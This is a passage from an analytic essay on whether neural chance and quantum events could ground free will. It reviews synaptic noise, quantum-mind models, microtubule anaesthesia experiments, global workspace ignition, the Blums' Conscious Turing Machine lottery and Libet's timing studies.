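Neurons signal one another at synapses, where an arriving spike may or may not release a packet of chemical transmitter. In *Quantum propensities in the brain cortex and free will*, Georgiev (2021) puts the probability of release in the cortex at 0.35 per spike.

Imagine a task in which everything depends on one such synapse. If an arriving spike releases a packet, the person presses left. If it doesn't, she presses right. Over 1,000 trials she presses left about 350 times. The experimenter measures the neuron's voltage, its calcium level and the time since its last spike, but none of them improves her forecast. She looks for runs and alternations and finds nothing unusual. (The record still isn't fully random by Kolmogorov's measure. Because "right" is more common, an efficient code could store the 1,000 presses in about 934 bits.)

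She has shown that she can't predict the presses, and her tests have found no pattern in them. But the exact positions and speeds of the molecules around the synapse, which she can't measure, may fix every release in advance. Or each release may be undetermined until it happens. Her record would be the same either way. If she learned to predict every release, she would have good reason to think that earlier events determine them. Failing to predict them is much weaker evidence that they are undetermined, because she may have missed a cause. She also can't rerun a trial from exactly the same state, because she can't put every molecule back where it was.

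Tracing the release to a quantum event would not settle whether it happened by chance. As Stapp (1995) explains in *Chance, Choice, and Consciousness*, physicists disagree about whether anything determines the result of a quantum measurement. On the textbook view, several results are possible, and nothing earlier determines which one occurs. In David Bohm's version of the theory, the whole course of history was fixed at the beginning of the universe. In Hugh Everett's, every result occurs, each in a separate branch of reality. No one could tell from brain recordings which of these versions is correct.

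### From a molecule to a movement

Neurons vary partly because their ion channels open and close as surrounding molecules jostle them, which makes the current into a cell fluctuate, and because synapses often fail to release transmitter. Networks can magnify these small irregularities or produce irregular activity of their own, as the simulated clusters of neurons did.

Some networks are chaotic, meaning two almost identical states soon develop into very different ones. Georgiev points out that chaos makes a deterministic system hard to predict but leaves every outcome determined. A chaotic network could still magnify the effect of an undetermined event. If a tiny difference doubled every 10 ms, for example, it would grow by a factor of about a million billion in half a second.

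For a microscopic event to change an action, something must amplify it, other events must not cancel it out, and the alternative actions must already be nearly tied. Amplification is possible, since a rod cell in the eye responds to a single photon. A simple calculation shows that cancelling out is the bigger obstacle.

Suppose spikes reach a neuron through 10,000 synapses at once. Each synapse releases transmitter with probability 0.35, independently of the others, and the neuron fires if enough synapses release. On average 3,500 do, with a standard deviation of about 48. If the neuron needs 3,500 releases to fire, it fires about half the time, but any particular synapse determines whether it fires in only about one trial in 120. If it needs 3,643 releases, three standard deviations above the average, the neuron hardly ever fires, and a particular synapse determines the outcome in about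 one trial in 11,000.

A single release of transmitter therefore probably didn't make the woman say "Osaka", but the chance claim doesn't require a single decisive event. When the neuron needs 3,500 releases to fire, no one synapse matters much, but whether the neuron fires depends on the total from 10,000 small chance events. If the individual releases are undetermined, so is the total. In the model of the donation experiment, noise likewise had a large effect only when the options were close.

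Georgiev treats the unpredictability of synapses as a measure of free will. In his account, the pathways that carry sensations in and commands out to the muscles release transmitter reliably, so the freedom lies in the cortex. He defines its amount as

*F* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and *p* is the probability of each. Someone equally likely to pick vanilla or chocolate ice cream exercises 1 bit of free will. At odds of 75 to 25 the amount falls to about 0.8 bits, and a certain choice contains none. A cortical synapse contributes 0.934 bits per spike, which Georgiev scales up to more than 96 terabytes per second for the whole cortex.

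We can learn little about actions from that total. A choice between left and right can contain at most one bit, so almost all of the supposed freedom must cancel out or affect something other than the choice. The formula also gives the highest score to choices in which the person has no preference, which makes it an odd measure of control.

### Where an agent could enter a quantum event

In quantum mechanics, a system can be in a superposition, a state that combines several possibilities. A measurement leaves only one of them, an event that many physicists call collapse. The Born rule gives the probability of each result from its weight in the superposition.

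Several writers have suggested that people make choices through events like this, but the Born rule creates a problem for this idea. If choices follow the rule's probabilities, over many trials they look exactly like throws of loaded dice. If they don't, quantum mechanics is wrong about brains. *How Free Will Could Will* cites an argument by Edward Gillis that the rule follows from the ban on faster-than-light signals, which would make the rule very hard to give up.

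In 1992 the physicist Friedrich Beck and the neurophysiologist John Eccles proposed that the mind changes the probability that synapses release their packets. In their model, a synapse releases its packet when a particle tunnels through an energy barrier, and a conscious intention briefly raises the probability of release at many synapses together, so the changes add up instead of cancelling out. If the probability rose from 0.35 to 0.36 at all 10,000 synapses in the earlier example, the expected number of releases would increase by 100, about two standard deviations. In this model the outcome is the agent's choice, and the conscious intention precedes and causes it. But according to the Born rule, the physical state fixes the probabilities, and the mind would be changing them without changing that state.

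Stapp's 1995 model removes chance from the selection. Unconscious processes leave the brain in a superposition of "templates for action", and the conscious event is the selection of one of them. The simplest version of his rule always selects the template with the greatest probability density. For two templates weighted 60 to 40, standard quantum mechanics predicts that the weaker one will be selected 40% of the time, but under Stapp's rule it never would be. He argues that nobody has verified the usual statistics for brain events controlled by conscious thought. His model therefore fits the formation claim quite well but contradicts the claims about chance and order.

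He later proposed a different role for the observer, who chooses a yes-or-no question through conscious effort, such as whether a certain template for action is in place. The answer is random, with probabilities given by the Born rule. In this account, the observer can hold the template in place until she acts by repeating the question very rapidly. This keeps the usual probabilities but leaves open what determines the question.

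*How Free Will Could Will* also places freedom in the choice of question, but attributes that choice to unconscious groups of molecules. The physicist George Svetlichny notes that some linked pairs of particles fit two descriptions equally well, each with its own set of possible results. If the surroundings favoured neither description, the pair might collapse according to either. He proposes that no law, not even one of probability, governs which description it follows, and that this selection is the free act. The Born rule then applies as usual to the possible results under that description. Because he identifies awareness with collapse, awareness always comes after the free act. He thinks an unconscious act of censorship could likewise precede Libet's conscious veto.

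Svetlichny acknowledges that nobody has shown that collapse happens inside such molecules, or that the ambiguity he needs exists there. In his example, either particle alone gives fifty-fifty results however the pair collapses, so the free act could affect behaviour only through something sensitive to both particles together. He also wants the molecules to act in line with the person's desires, but choices that reliably matched those desires would show a statistical pattern. He admits that readers may feel "a certain contradiction" here.

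The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, explores the related idea of a physical unpredictability that probabilities cannot describe. He looks for it in the starting conditions of the universe instead of its laws, and says he remains sceptical. A commenter on his blog asked how anyone could distinguish it from ordinary randomness. The question is just as hard for Svetlichny, because any finite record of left and right presses is compatible with some set of probabilities.

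Others keep the Born probabilities and still call the result a choice. In Georgiev's account, the probabilities are the agent's own leanings. When the surroundings in effect measure the brain, the result is what the conscious agent chose, so consciousness is present at the selection. This is consistent with quantum mechanics, but a random process with the same probabilities would produce the same record.

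Gambini and Pullin (2025) propose in *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* that experience belongs to a linked quantum system that interacts with the brain's neurons. In their account, an experience begins when an event puts that system into a particular state and ends when the system produces a result, such as making neurons fire. Consciousness therefore comes before the selection of a result and ends with it. The selection is random within the quantum probabilities, but they believe that human freedom is more than chance. They think it would require an ethical or aesthetic orientation that people can be aware of, and they leave this problem unsolved.

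They also doubt that Libet's task captures real decisions. One of them imagines that he is writing when a relative calls him to repair an appliance. He decides to finish his idea first, and once he feels satisfied with it, automatic processes start the movement of getting up. The brain activity just before he stands might then reveal little about his decision. They would rather study something like an inexperienced cook preparing a dish.

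The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff place the decisive events in microtubules, protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reviews their theory, Orch OR. In this theory, a superposition in the tubes collapses by itself after a time *t* = ħ/*E*, where ħ is a constant of nature and *E* is the gravitational energy associated with the separation between the superposition's parts. More protein in the superposition means a larger *E* and a faster collapse. An early version had a collapse every 25 ms, which required about 20 billion tubulins, the proteins that make up the tubes.

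In Orch OR, a moment of consciousness occurs with each collapse, and *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) describes these events as beyond any computable process. But such an event could still be determined, since earlier events could fix its result even if no step-by-step procedure could calculate it. As it stands, the theory therefore doesn't support the chance claim, and it would need a further argument to show that the collapse is the agent's choice.

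Merle (2018), in *Modelling of consciousness and interpretation of quantum mechanics*, comes closest to the unconscious-selection hypothesis. In this model, the brain imagines several possible decisions, keeps the best ones and takes one of those at random. But Merle builds on Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, so the brain takes all of the best decisions, each in a different branch. The choice looks random to each version of the person, but across all the branches none of these decisions is selected over the others. In each branch, the mind perceives a decision when the imagined result appears there, and feels that it caused that result.

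| | Is the outcome chance or the agent's choice? | Where is consciousness? |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and Eccles | The agent's choice, made by changing the odds | Before the selection, as its cause |
| Stapp, 1995 version | A conscious choice, with no chance | At the selection |
| The later question-and-answer version | The question is chosen, the answer is chance | In posing the question |
| Penrose and Hameroff | A non-computable event | At the collapse |
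| Georgiev | The agent's choice, within fixed odds | At the selection |
| *How Free Will Could Will* | A free choice of question, then chance | After the free act |
| Gambini and Pullin | Random, but supposedly more than chance | Before the selection and up to it |
| Merle | Apparent chance, since every option occurs | After the apparent selection |

Most of these proposals seem to contradict the order claim, but many are about felt experience, while the order claim is about conscious access. *Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness* (2025) defends the view that every elementary particle has experience. Even if that were true, a quantum event could involve some experience and still occur well before the person could report her choice.

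### How long a quantum state can last

Contact with the surroundings quickly destroys the relations between the parts of a superposition, a process called decoherence. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated that this would take about 10⁻¹³ seconds in microtubules, whereas a neuron's spike lasts about 10⁻³ seconds.

Defenders of Orch OR reply that Tegmark used the wrong distance between the parts of the superposition. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* that the corrected calculation gives 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. Ma and Wang give 10⁻¹⁶ seconds for what appears to be the same correction, but this must be a mistake because it would make the problem worse. They also cite an experiment in which a quantum state in microtubules lasted about 10⁻⁸ seconds. Even 10⁻⁴ seconds is 250 times shorter than the 25 ms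 in the original theory. In later versions, collapses occur about every 10⁻⁷ seconds, and rapid vibrations combine into slower rhythms, much as two musical notes close in pitch produce a beat. How events in microtubules would affect the whole brain is still poorly understood.

Stapp had already argued that decoherence might be less of a problem than it seems. He calculated that a calcium ion leaving a channel one nanometre wide would spread out as a wave to about 0.04 cm in 200 microseconds if it moved freely. Ions in water collide constantly, which should prevent this. Stapp answered that collisions confine an ion less if the molecules it hits are spread out too. He added that even a modest spread could matter when huge numbers of ions are involved.

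Gambini and Pullin propose Posner molecules as a possible location for their quantum system. These small clusters of calcium and phosphate might protect the magnetic states of atomic nuclei for seconds or longer. Later calculations suggest much shorter times, and Ma and Wang report that nobody has directly observed the required quantum links between nuclei in these clusters.

Decoherence is a serious objection to theories that need long-lasting superpositions, but it doesn't rule out chance. If collapse is real and nothing determines its result, a superposition that lasts 10⁻¹³ seconds can still end in an undetermined outcome. Such outcomes could contribute to the molecular jostling that opens ion channels and releases transmitter. This would make neural noise partly undetermined without giving the brain any special quantum ability.

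### What anaesthetics reveal about microtubules

If consciousness depends on quantum activity in microtubules, anaesthetics might work by disturbing that activity, and drugs that stabilise microtubules might delay unconsciousness. Khan and colleagues tested this in eight male rats with epothilone B, a cancer drug that stabilises microtubules. They put each rat in a chamber with 4% isoflurane, a common anaesthetic gas, and timed how long it took to lose the reflex of turning over when placed on its back. On average, the rats took 69 seconds longer after receiving the drug, and seven of the eight had longer average times. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

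Every session with the drug came after the sessions without it, so some of the drug's apparent effect might be due to the rats becoming more tolerant of the gas. The researchers estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 seconds, and that estimate was not reliably different from zero. But when they left out eight unusual measurements, the 95% interval for the drug's effect was 13 to 43 seconds, which includes 40. In four other rats that never received the drug, the time also rose by 69 seconds, though over about 70 days. A group receiving only dummy injections on the same schedule would have made the result much easier to interpret.

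*Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice* (2025) found the opposite effect with a closely related stabiliser, epothilone D. Two weeks of daily treatment made mice more sensitive, lowering the concentration at which half of them lost the reflex from 0.97% to 0.75%. Paclitaxel, another stabiliser, made mice in the same study slightly less sensitive, raising that concentration from 0.98% to 1.05%. Neither drug significantly changed how long the mice took to lose the reflex, the measure used in the rat experiment.

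*Conscious active inference II*, from the laboratory that ran the rat experiment, says that the mouse results "dramatically confirmed" the link between microtubule drugs and isoflurane. The results support some link, but not the prediction that stabilising microtubules delays unconsciousness. Isoflurane could also plausibly act on other targets. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* traces part of the gas's effect to a protein that releases calcium inside cells.

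Experiments on isolated microtubules test the quantum part of the theory more directly. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that energy from light travelled about 6.6 nanometres along the tubes. The anaesthetic etomidate reduced this distance to 5.6 nanometres, and isoflurane reduced it to 5.8. This shows that anaesthetics can affect energy transfer in microtubules outside the body, but not that the brain uses this transfer to produce consciousness.

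None of these experiments tested how an animal selects an action. Microtubules also carry materials through neurons, so disturbing them could cause unconsciousness without involving quantum effects. Khan and colleagues accept that their result may fit non-quantum theories. Even if microtubules proved essential for consciousness, they might only keep the animal awake while other processes determined what it did.

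To study selection, researchers would need to change the suspected quantum process in an awake animal choosing between two nearly equal options. They could adapt a method described by Ma and Wang, in which researchers compared two forms of calcium in anaesthetised mice. The forms are chemically almost identical but have different nuclear magnetism, so they should have had different effects if the magnetic states of nuclei mattered. They lightened the anaesthesia about equally. Researchers could try the same substitution while animals chose between left and right for equal rewards. If it changed their choices in a way ordinary chemistry couldn't explain, nuclear magnetism would probably have some role in selection, but the experiment wouldn't show that the choices were undetermined.

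## Models in which chance decides what becomes conscious

Neural noise could affect a choice by affecting what comes to mind, before any movement is under way. If a woman names the first city she thinks of, and that city is Osaka, whatever made her think of Osaka first also determined her answer. Two models that build on global workspace theory describe how chance could play this role.

Bernard Baars, a cognitive neuroscientist, proposed global workspace theory in 1988. He compared the mind to a theatre with a vast audience of unconscious specialists, each with its own task, such as recognising faces or retrieving words. Whatever is conscious at the moment is on a small, brightly lit stage that the whole audience can see. Conscious access means roughly that all the specialists can use an item on the stage, so the person can describe it, remember it or act on it. Because the stage holds very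 little, the theory must also explain how one item gets there ahead of the rest.

### Ignition in a simulated cortex

Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, treat the workspace as a set of neurons whose long fibres connect distant parts of the cortex. They simulated a tiny version of it, built from columns of 120 neurons. Each column represented a patch of cortex and the part of the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) that exchanges signals with it. They arranged eight columns in four levels, from an early sensory area up to higher areas, with one column at each level for each of two rival stimuli. Columns for the same stimulus excited one another across levels, while rival columns on the same level inhibited each other.

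A very brief stimulus sent a pulse of spikes up through the levels, and the activity then died away. With a slightly longer stimulus, the higher areas became active enough to send signals back down and re-excite the areas that had excited them. The activity then sustained itself for 200–300 ms, long after the stimulus had ended, and suppressed the rival columns. Dehaene and Changeux propose that this sudden, self-sustaining rise, called ignition, is how a stimulus enters consciousness. When they disabled the downward connections, ignition never occurred. A 5 ms stimulus could be enough when the network's level of alertness was high, but at a lower level the stimulus had to last more than 30 ms.

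Close to the threshold, the same stimulus sometimes caused ignition and sometimes didn't. In 100 trials with an identical 15 ms stimulus, the first wave of spikes usually appeared, but the second, sustained wave was either strong or missing, with little in between. The two kinds of trial looked almost the same until about 110 ms after the stimulus, then diverged sharply. The difference came from what the network happened to be doing when the stimulus arrived. Dehaene and Changeux tried to predict ignition from several overall measures of that earlier activity. Only the phase of a rhythm in the lowest area helped, and the evidence for it was weak, because its p value was barely below 0.05 and they had tested other measures too.

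They describe ignition near the threshold as a random process, but this simulation was deterministic. Once they had set it up, its equations fixed every spike, so anyone who knew the exact state of every neuron could have predicted every ignition. They also built a version in which each neuron's firing threshold varied randomly from moment to moment. It behaved in much the same way, so they reported only the deterministic results for the full network. Ignition, like chaos, can therefore make a thought unpredictable even if it is determined, but it could also amplify undetermined differences.

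At high levels of alertness, the network also produced a steady series of ignitions without any stimulus. These nearly always started at the top level and spread downwards. When the network had more than two rival groups of neurons, they ignited in random order. Dehaene and Changeux compare this to William James's "stream" of thought.

This is fairly close to the unconscious-selection hypothesis, since several possible contents compete and one becomes conscious for no outside reason. But the contents in the simulation were only labels for groups of neurons. None represented an action, and the network could not carry one out.

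A spontaneous ignition could also block new information. Because the simulation was deterministic, Dehaene and Changeux could rerun the same stretch of activity and add a rival stimulus at different moments. If the stimulus arrived just before the spontaneous ignition, it ignited and prevented the spontaneous one, but if it arrived during the ignition, it produced only a brief pulse. They suggest this is why people absorbed in thought can miss something in plain sight. It also means that a thought that becomes conscious by chance can briefly block awareness of a fact that would have counted against it.

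### From slow noise to a sudden thought

Moutard and colleagues use ignition to connect the brain's response to a sight or sound with its activity at rest. The response is a burst within a fraction of a second, whereas resting activity drifts up and down over many seconds. They propose that the same loops of mutually exciting neurons produce both.

As a simplified calculation, suppose that a group of neurons on its own would lose 63% of any extra activity in 100 ms, and that the loops return a fraction *w* of what leaks away. The same loss then takes 100/(1 − *w*) ms. If *w* is 0.95, it takes two seconds, so the group adds up noise over seconds, much like the leaky accumulator. If *w* rises above 1, the loops return more than the group loses, and the activity grows faster and faster instead of fading. In Dehaene and Changeux's simulation, the downward connections could raise *w*, because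 they pass more current into a neuron that is already excited.

Moutard and colleagues predict that people will be unaware of the slow activity below the threshold. They cite an experiment by Shibata and colleagues, who rewarded people in a brain scanner whenever the spontaneous activity in their visual cortex resembled the pattern for a particular image. The participants learned to produce the pattern more often and became better at seeing the image, but when asked which image they had been training on, they could only guess. This is good evidence that spontaneous activity can carry specific content and affect later behaviour without reaching awareness, but it doesn't show that such activity ever makes that content conscious.

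For that step, Moutard and colleagues rely on slow build-ups before spontaneous events:

- *Free recall.* Gelbard-Sagiv and colleagues recorded from single neurons in the brains of patients who were remembering video clips they had seen earlier. Firing increased several seconds before a patient recalled a clip, but there was no such build-up when the patients were watching the clips.
- *Pupil dilation.* Yellin and colleagues scanned people who were resting with their eyes open. Before their pupils widened, activity rose slowly in a network associated with mind-wandering. The model that best matched the data had a slow rise to a threshold, followed by a rapid burst.
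- *Movement.* The readiness potential precedes voluntary movements, and people are usually unaware of the build-up.

The recall experiment is probably the most relevant to naming a city, since the patients had to come up with something from memory. But as Moutard and colleagues describe it, it shows a rise before the clip that the patient recalled, not a competition among several clips. The pupil study avoids giving people a task, but nobody asked them what they were thinking, so the researchers had to assume that a wider pupil meant a new thought. Because all three findings come from looking backwards from an event, they have the same problem as the readiness potential, which is that similar rises may often have faded without producing a memory, a thought or a movement.

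Moutard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a weak electric current applied over two brain areas made people aware sooner of their intention to move in a task like Libet's. Moutard and colleagues attribute this to larger spontaneous fluctuations in brain activity. But the current also made neurons more excitable, which could have brought them closer to the threshold even if the fluctuations had stayed the same.

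They list several problems with their proposal. Bursts that look like ignition can occur in the primary visual cortex without awareness, and nobody knows how an ignition in one place spreads its content to the rest of the cortex. Many neural responses come in degrees, which is hard to reconcile with an all-or-nothing account. They also ask whether anyone can demonstrate their model's central claim that slow fluctuations cause spontaneous acts and thoughts.

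The readiness potential is particularly hard for the model to explain because no ignition seems to follow it in the network that produces it. Moutard and colleagues therefore suggest a chain of networks, in which activity too weak to ignite one network can still ignite another that has a lower threshold. This addresses the difficulty but weakens what the model implies about timing. In a single network, the same threshold crossing produces awareness and starts the movement, but with several networks, one crossing could start the movement and a different one could make the person aware of it, in either order.

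### A lottery with ten million tickets

In the Conscious Turing Machine (CTM), a mathematical model by the computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum, a random draw replaces ignition, so one can calculate the exact chance that something becomes conscious.

The machine that Blum and Blum describe has more than ten million unconscious processors and a stage that holds one item. Its clock ticks about ten times a second. At every tick, each processor submits a *chunk*, a small packet that includes a message of roughly a line of text and a numerical rating of its importance. The chunks compete in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the winner reaches the stage. One tick later, all the processors receive it as a broadcast, and the machine becomes aware of it.

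A *coin-flip neuron* settles each match. If the two chunks have values *a* and *b*, the first wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), so a chunk with value 5 has a 5/6 chance of beating a chunk with value 1. The winner carries its own message and the sum of both values into the next match.

Suppose that someone has asked for a city and four processors submit "Osaka" with a value of 5, "Nairobi" with 1, "Lisbon" with 3 and a reminder about the kettle with 1. Osaka meets Nairobi in the first round, and Lisbon meets the kettle. Osaka wins its match with probability 5/6 and enters the final with a value of 6. Whichever chunk wins the other match enters with a value of 4. Osaka therefore reaches the stage with probability

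5/6 × 6/10 = 5/10 = 0.5

The 6 cancels, leaving Osaka's value divided by the total of all four. The same cancellation happens at every level of a larger tournament, so a chunk's chance of winning is always its share of the total value, wherever it starts.

If winners carried forward only their own value, the result would be different. Osaka would enter the final with a value of 5 and meet Lisbon, worth 3, three times in four, or the kettle, worth 1, the rest of the time. Its chance would be

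5/6 × (3/4 × 5/8 + 1/4 × 5/6) ≈ 0.56

and it would depend on the seating.

| | Osaka (5) | Nairobi (1) | Lisbon (3) | Kettle (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners carry the sum, any seating | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Winners carry their own value, Osaka meets Nairobi first | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Winners carry their own value, Osaka meets Lisbon first | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

These small differences can become enormous in a large tournament. The Blums imagine that half of the processors, all on the left side of the tree, submit equally important chunks, while the right side has only one chunk of that importance. If winners carried only their own value, the lone chunk would reach the stage almost half the time, and the millions of equally important chunks on the left would share the rest. Processors can't change position in the tree, so what the machine became aware of would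 depend heavily on where each processor happened to be wired.

The Blums included chance in the tournament because they found that chunks shared the stage badly without it, not to make the machine free. *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (Blum and Blum, 2024) gives the example of two chunks with values of 1,024 and 1,025. If the higher value always won, the second chunk could hold the stage indefinitely and the machine would never become conscious of the first. With the lottery, each chunk gets the stage about half the time.

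The odds also depend on what the machine has learned. When a processor's chunk loses to one that turns out to be less useful, the processor assigns higher values in future. When its chunk wins but turns out to be less useful than another, it assigns lower ones. Each correction roughly doubles or halves the value. If Lisbon kept turning out to be the better answer, its value might rise to 6 and Osaka's fall to 2.5. Lisbon's probability of reaching the stage would then rise from 30% to 57%, though chance would still decide each tournament.

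### What the Blums say about free will

With ten million processors, the tournament has about 23 rounds, so a chunk takes about 2.3 seconds to reach the stage and another tenth of a second to reach the processors. Blum and Blum regard this delay as consistent with Libet's finding that brain activity precedes awareness of a decision. The agreement isn't very impressive, because the delay depends on choices they made for convenience. If ten chunks competed in each match instead of two, a chunk would reach the stage in about 0.7 seconds. Brain activity typically preceded awareness by about 0.35 seconds in Libet's experiment, while Soon and colleagues found predictive activity up to ten seconds ahead.

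The selection also takes place during the delay, rather than before it. In the four-chunk example, Osaka has a 50% chance of winning at the start and a 60% chance once it has beaten Nairobi, but Lisbon or the kettle could still win. The final coin flip completes the selection, and awareness follows one tick later. If the readiness potential corresponds to anything in this model, its start is more like the start of the tournament than the result. The Blums make a similar point in the 2024 paper. One processor may have proposed the eventual decision early, but others were proposing different ones, so the machine had arguably not yet decided.

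The Blums count a decision as free only if it breaks the laws of physics, and conclude that nobody has free will. That follows easily from their definition, but neither compatibilists nor most libertarians define free will this way. A libertarian can hold that the laws of physics allow several outcomes and that a free choice is one of them. The Blums say their view is close to Dehaene's, but he calls decisions "genuinely free" when they come from unimpeded conscious deliberation, so part of the disagreement is about what "free" means.

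They are more interested in the *feeling* of free will, which they describe as knowing that one faces a choice, can work out some of the consequences of each option and can pick whichever seems best in the time available. Their example is a CTM playing chess. The question of which move to make reaches the stage, processors respond with suggestions, and some of these also reach the stage. The machine is aware of this exchange but not of most of the work behind it, so a decision can seem "plucked from thin air". It knows that it has options but doesn't yet know which it will choose.

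The model does not require true randomness. If the coin-flip neurons used pseudo-random numbers, the machine would deliberate in the same way and feel just as free. This is a good argument that feeling free is no evidence of undetermined choices. The Blums also say that experiments like Libet's provide no argument for or against free will. This must be true on their definition, since no measurement of timing could show that a decision had broken the laws of physics, but the timing might still matter on other definitions.

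The Blums apply their model to machines and argue in the 2024 paper that conscious AI is inevitable, partly because someone could build a CTM. In their account, a machine "pays conscious attention" to a chunk when all its processors receive it, but subjective experience also requires the processors to retrieve the chunk's meaning. The lottery therefore determines only what the machine attends to. The Blums acknowledge that some researchers, including Anil Seth, think consciousness requires a living organism. Their lottery shows that a random process could fairly select one item from millions, but not that the human brain uses such a process to make choices.

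### Coming to mind and being chosen

Both models explain how something becomes conscious, but what a person becomes aware of isn't always what she chooses. Chance may bring Osaka to the woman's mind, and she might then reject it because she thinks it is too obvious and say "Lisbon" instead.

In the Blums' examples, these two events are separate. In one, a person at a party can't remember someone's name. One processor's suggestion that the name begins with S wins its lottery, reaches the stage and is broadcast to all the other processors, but it is wrong. A later broadcast suggests T, and eventually another processor supplies "Tina". In another example, a machine stands at the top of a staircase. One broadcast predicts what will happen if it starts down the stairs, and a later one gives the command to walk. The machine is therefore aware of the option before it commits to it.

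Actions in the CTM can also bypass the stage. Processors can send commands straight to the machine's limbs, and processors that have often worked together form direct links. A machine that has learned to ride a bicycle could swerve to avoid a car before any information about the car reached the stage. The lottery would have played no part in selecting that action, even though awareness came afterwards.

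Some simple arithmetic shows how much difference rejection can make. Suppose that the four chunks come to mind with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, as before, and that whenever the woman rejects one, she draws again with the same odds. If *p* is the chance that an option comes to mind on a given draw and *a* is the chance that she accepts it when it does, then the chance that she finally chooses it is

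*pa* / (the sum of *pa* over all the options)

She never gives the kettle as an answer. If she accepts any city that comes to mind, she says "Osaka" five times in nine. But suppose she knows her questioner has just been to Lisbon, so she always accepts Lisbon and accepts each of the other cities only one time in ten. She now says "Lisbon" 83% of the time and "Osaka" 14%. The lottery is the same in both cases, but in the second it mostly affects how long she takes to answer, which is a little under three draws on average.

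Chance still limits what she can choose, because she can't accept a city that never comes to mind. There is a 34% chance that Lisbon won't come up in three draws, but only a 3% chance that it won't in ten. Luck therefore matters most when she has to answer quickly, or when she has no reason to turn down the first acceptable city. In those cases, she almost always chooses the acceptable city that comes to mind first, so if chance decided what came to mind, it would in effect decide her choice. When she considers several options first, she is aware of them before she settles on one, so the order claim fails even if chance supplied them all. Two-stage models of free will have this structure.

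Chance may also affect evaluation. In the CTM, the thought that her questioner has just been to Lisbon is another chunk, and it could lose its lottery. She might then say "Osaka" because, by chance, a good reason against it didn't come to mind. The values reduce this risk, since an important reason gets better odds and can enter again at the next tick, but they don't remove it. Dehaene and Changeux describe the workspace as a place where hypotheses can be "entertained and discarded at will", but their simulation leaves out the reward-based systems that would evaluate them, so it can't show how much of the initial luck would remain after evaluation.

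An experimenter could test whether people simply accept the first city that comes to mind or evaluate and reject some cities before answering. On some trials, people would be asked for the first city that comes to mind, and on others for whichever city they would like to name. If they simply accept the first one, the two instructions should produce similar answers at similar speeds. If they evaluate and reject some, they should take longer under the second instruction and more often name cities they have a reason to prefer.

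## When awareness of a choice begins

The woman who answers "Osaka" is conscious the whole time, even if her brain selects the answer unconsciously. She hears the question, sees the person asking it and perhaps feels some pressure to reply. At some point she also becomes aware that "Osaka" will be her answer, but she was already conscious before then.

"The moment consciousness begins" could mean the moment she becomes aware of a particular choice. It could also mean the moment she begins to experience something that has just happened, such as the sound of the question, or the moment a being becomes conscious at all.

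Researchers ask the last of these questions about subjects as different as an unresponsive patient in intensive care, a second-trimester fetus and a lobster, all listed in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. In *L’ignition, une signature cérébrale de l’accès à la conscience*, a lecture from his 2025–2026 course, Dehaene describes evidence from infants who saw a face flash before another image masked it. They turned towards the face only if it lasted at least 100 ms. By five months, infants' brains showed a late, sudden response to visible faces, much like the adult one but about three times slower. None of this depends on how the brain selects an action, since an infant could be conscious of a face without choosing anything.

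The unconscious-selection hypothesis directly concerns only awareness of a choice. Theories about when a sight or sound becomes conscious, including those that identify a conscious moment with a quantum collapse, are about perception. They are relevant here because they suggest how long it might take before a person can report what the brain has selected.

### After, at or before the selection

Awareness could come after the selection, as Libet and Palmer believe. The woman's brain would then have selected Osaka a short time before she could say so. If her questioner mentioned Lisbon in that interval, it would be too late to influence the selection, though she might still stop herself from speaking.

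Awareness could instead come at the selection. In the simplest version of Moutard and colleagues' model, one threshold crossing both commits the brain to an answer and makes the person aware of it. Or awareness could come before the selection, so that the woman has both Osaka and Lisbon in mind while either could still be selected.

If she could answer instantly, interrupting her would show which order was right:

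| Awareness comes | Just before the selection, she can name | Just after the selection, she can name |
|---|---|---|
| After the selection | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| At the selection | Nothing yet | Osaka |
| Before the selection | Osaka and Lisbon | Osaka, and Lisbon as the city she rejected |

Mixtures are possible. She might consciously compare the two cities for several seconds, and then her brain might settle on Osaka a tenth of a second before she knows it. She would become aware of the outcome slightly late, but she would have been aware of the options while they were competing. That is much less surprising than if she had been unaware of the options until the competition was over.

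### Libet's half-second

Libet had a general reason to expect awareness to be late. Before he studied intentions, he had applied trains of electrical pulses to the part of the cortex that handles touch in awake neurosurgical patients. At the weakest current that could produce a feeling, the train had to last about 500 ms. If he shortened it by 10–20%, patients were sure they had felt nothing. He inferred that an ordinary touch also requires about half a second of cortical activity before a person feels it. Libet (1999) concluded that "we do not experience our sensory world immediately, in real time".

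Libet, Wright and colleagues tested this in *Subjective Referral of the Timing for a Conscious Sensory Experience* (1979) by asking patients which of two sensations came first. Suppose a train of pulses to the cortex starts at time zero and a single pulse reaches the skin 200 ms later. If both take half a second to reach awareness, the patient should feel the cortical stimulus at 500 ms and the skin pulse at 700 ms. But the six patients mostly reported feeling the skin pulse first, even when it came near the end of the cortical train.

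Libet proposed that the feeling of a touch on the skin takes half a second to arise, but that the brain then dates it back to the cortex's first response to the touch, about 15 ms after the pulse. He thought his earlier experiments had ruled out the obvious alternative, that a touch on the skin doesn't need half a second to be felt. To test his proposal, he stimulated a pathway below the cortex that carries touch signals. A train of pulses there also had to last some time before patients felt it, but its first pulse produced the early cortical response. If his proposal was right, patients should have felt the train as starting with that first pulse.

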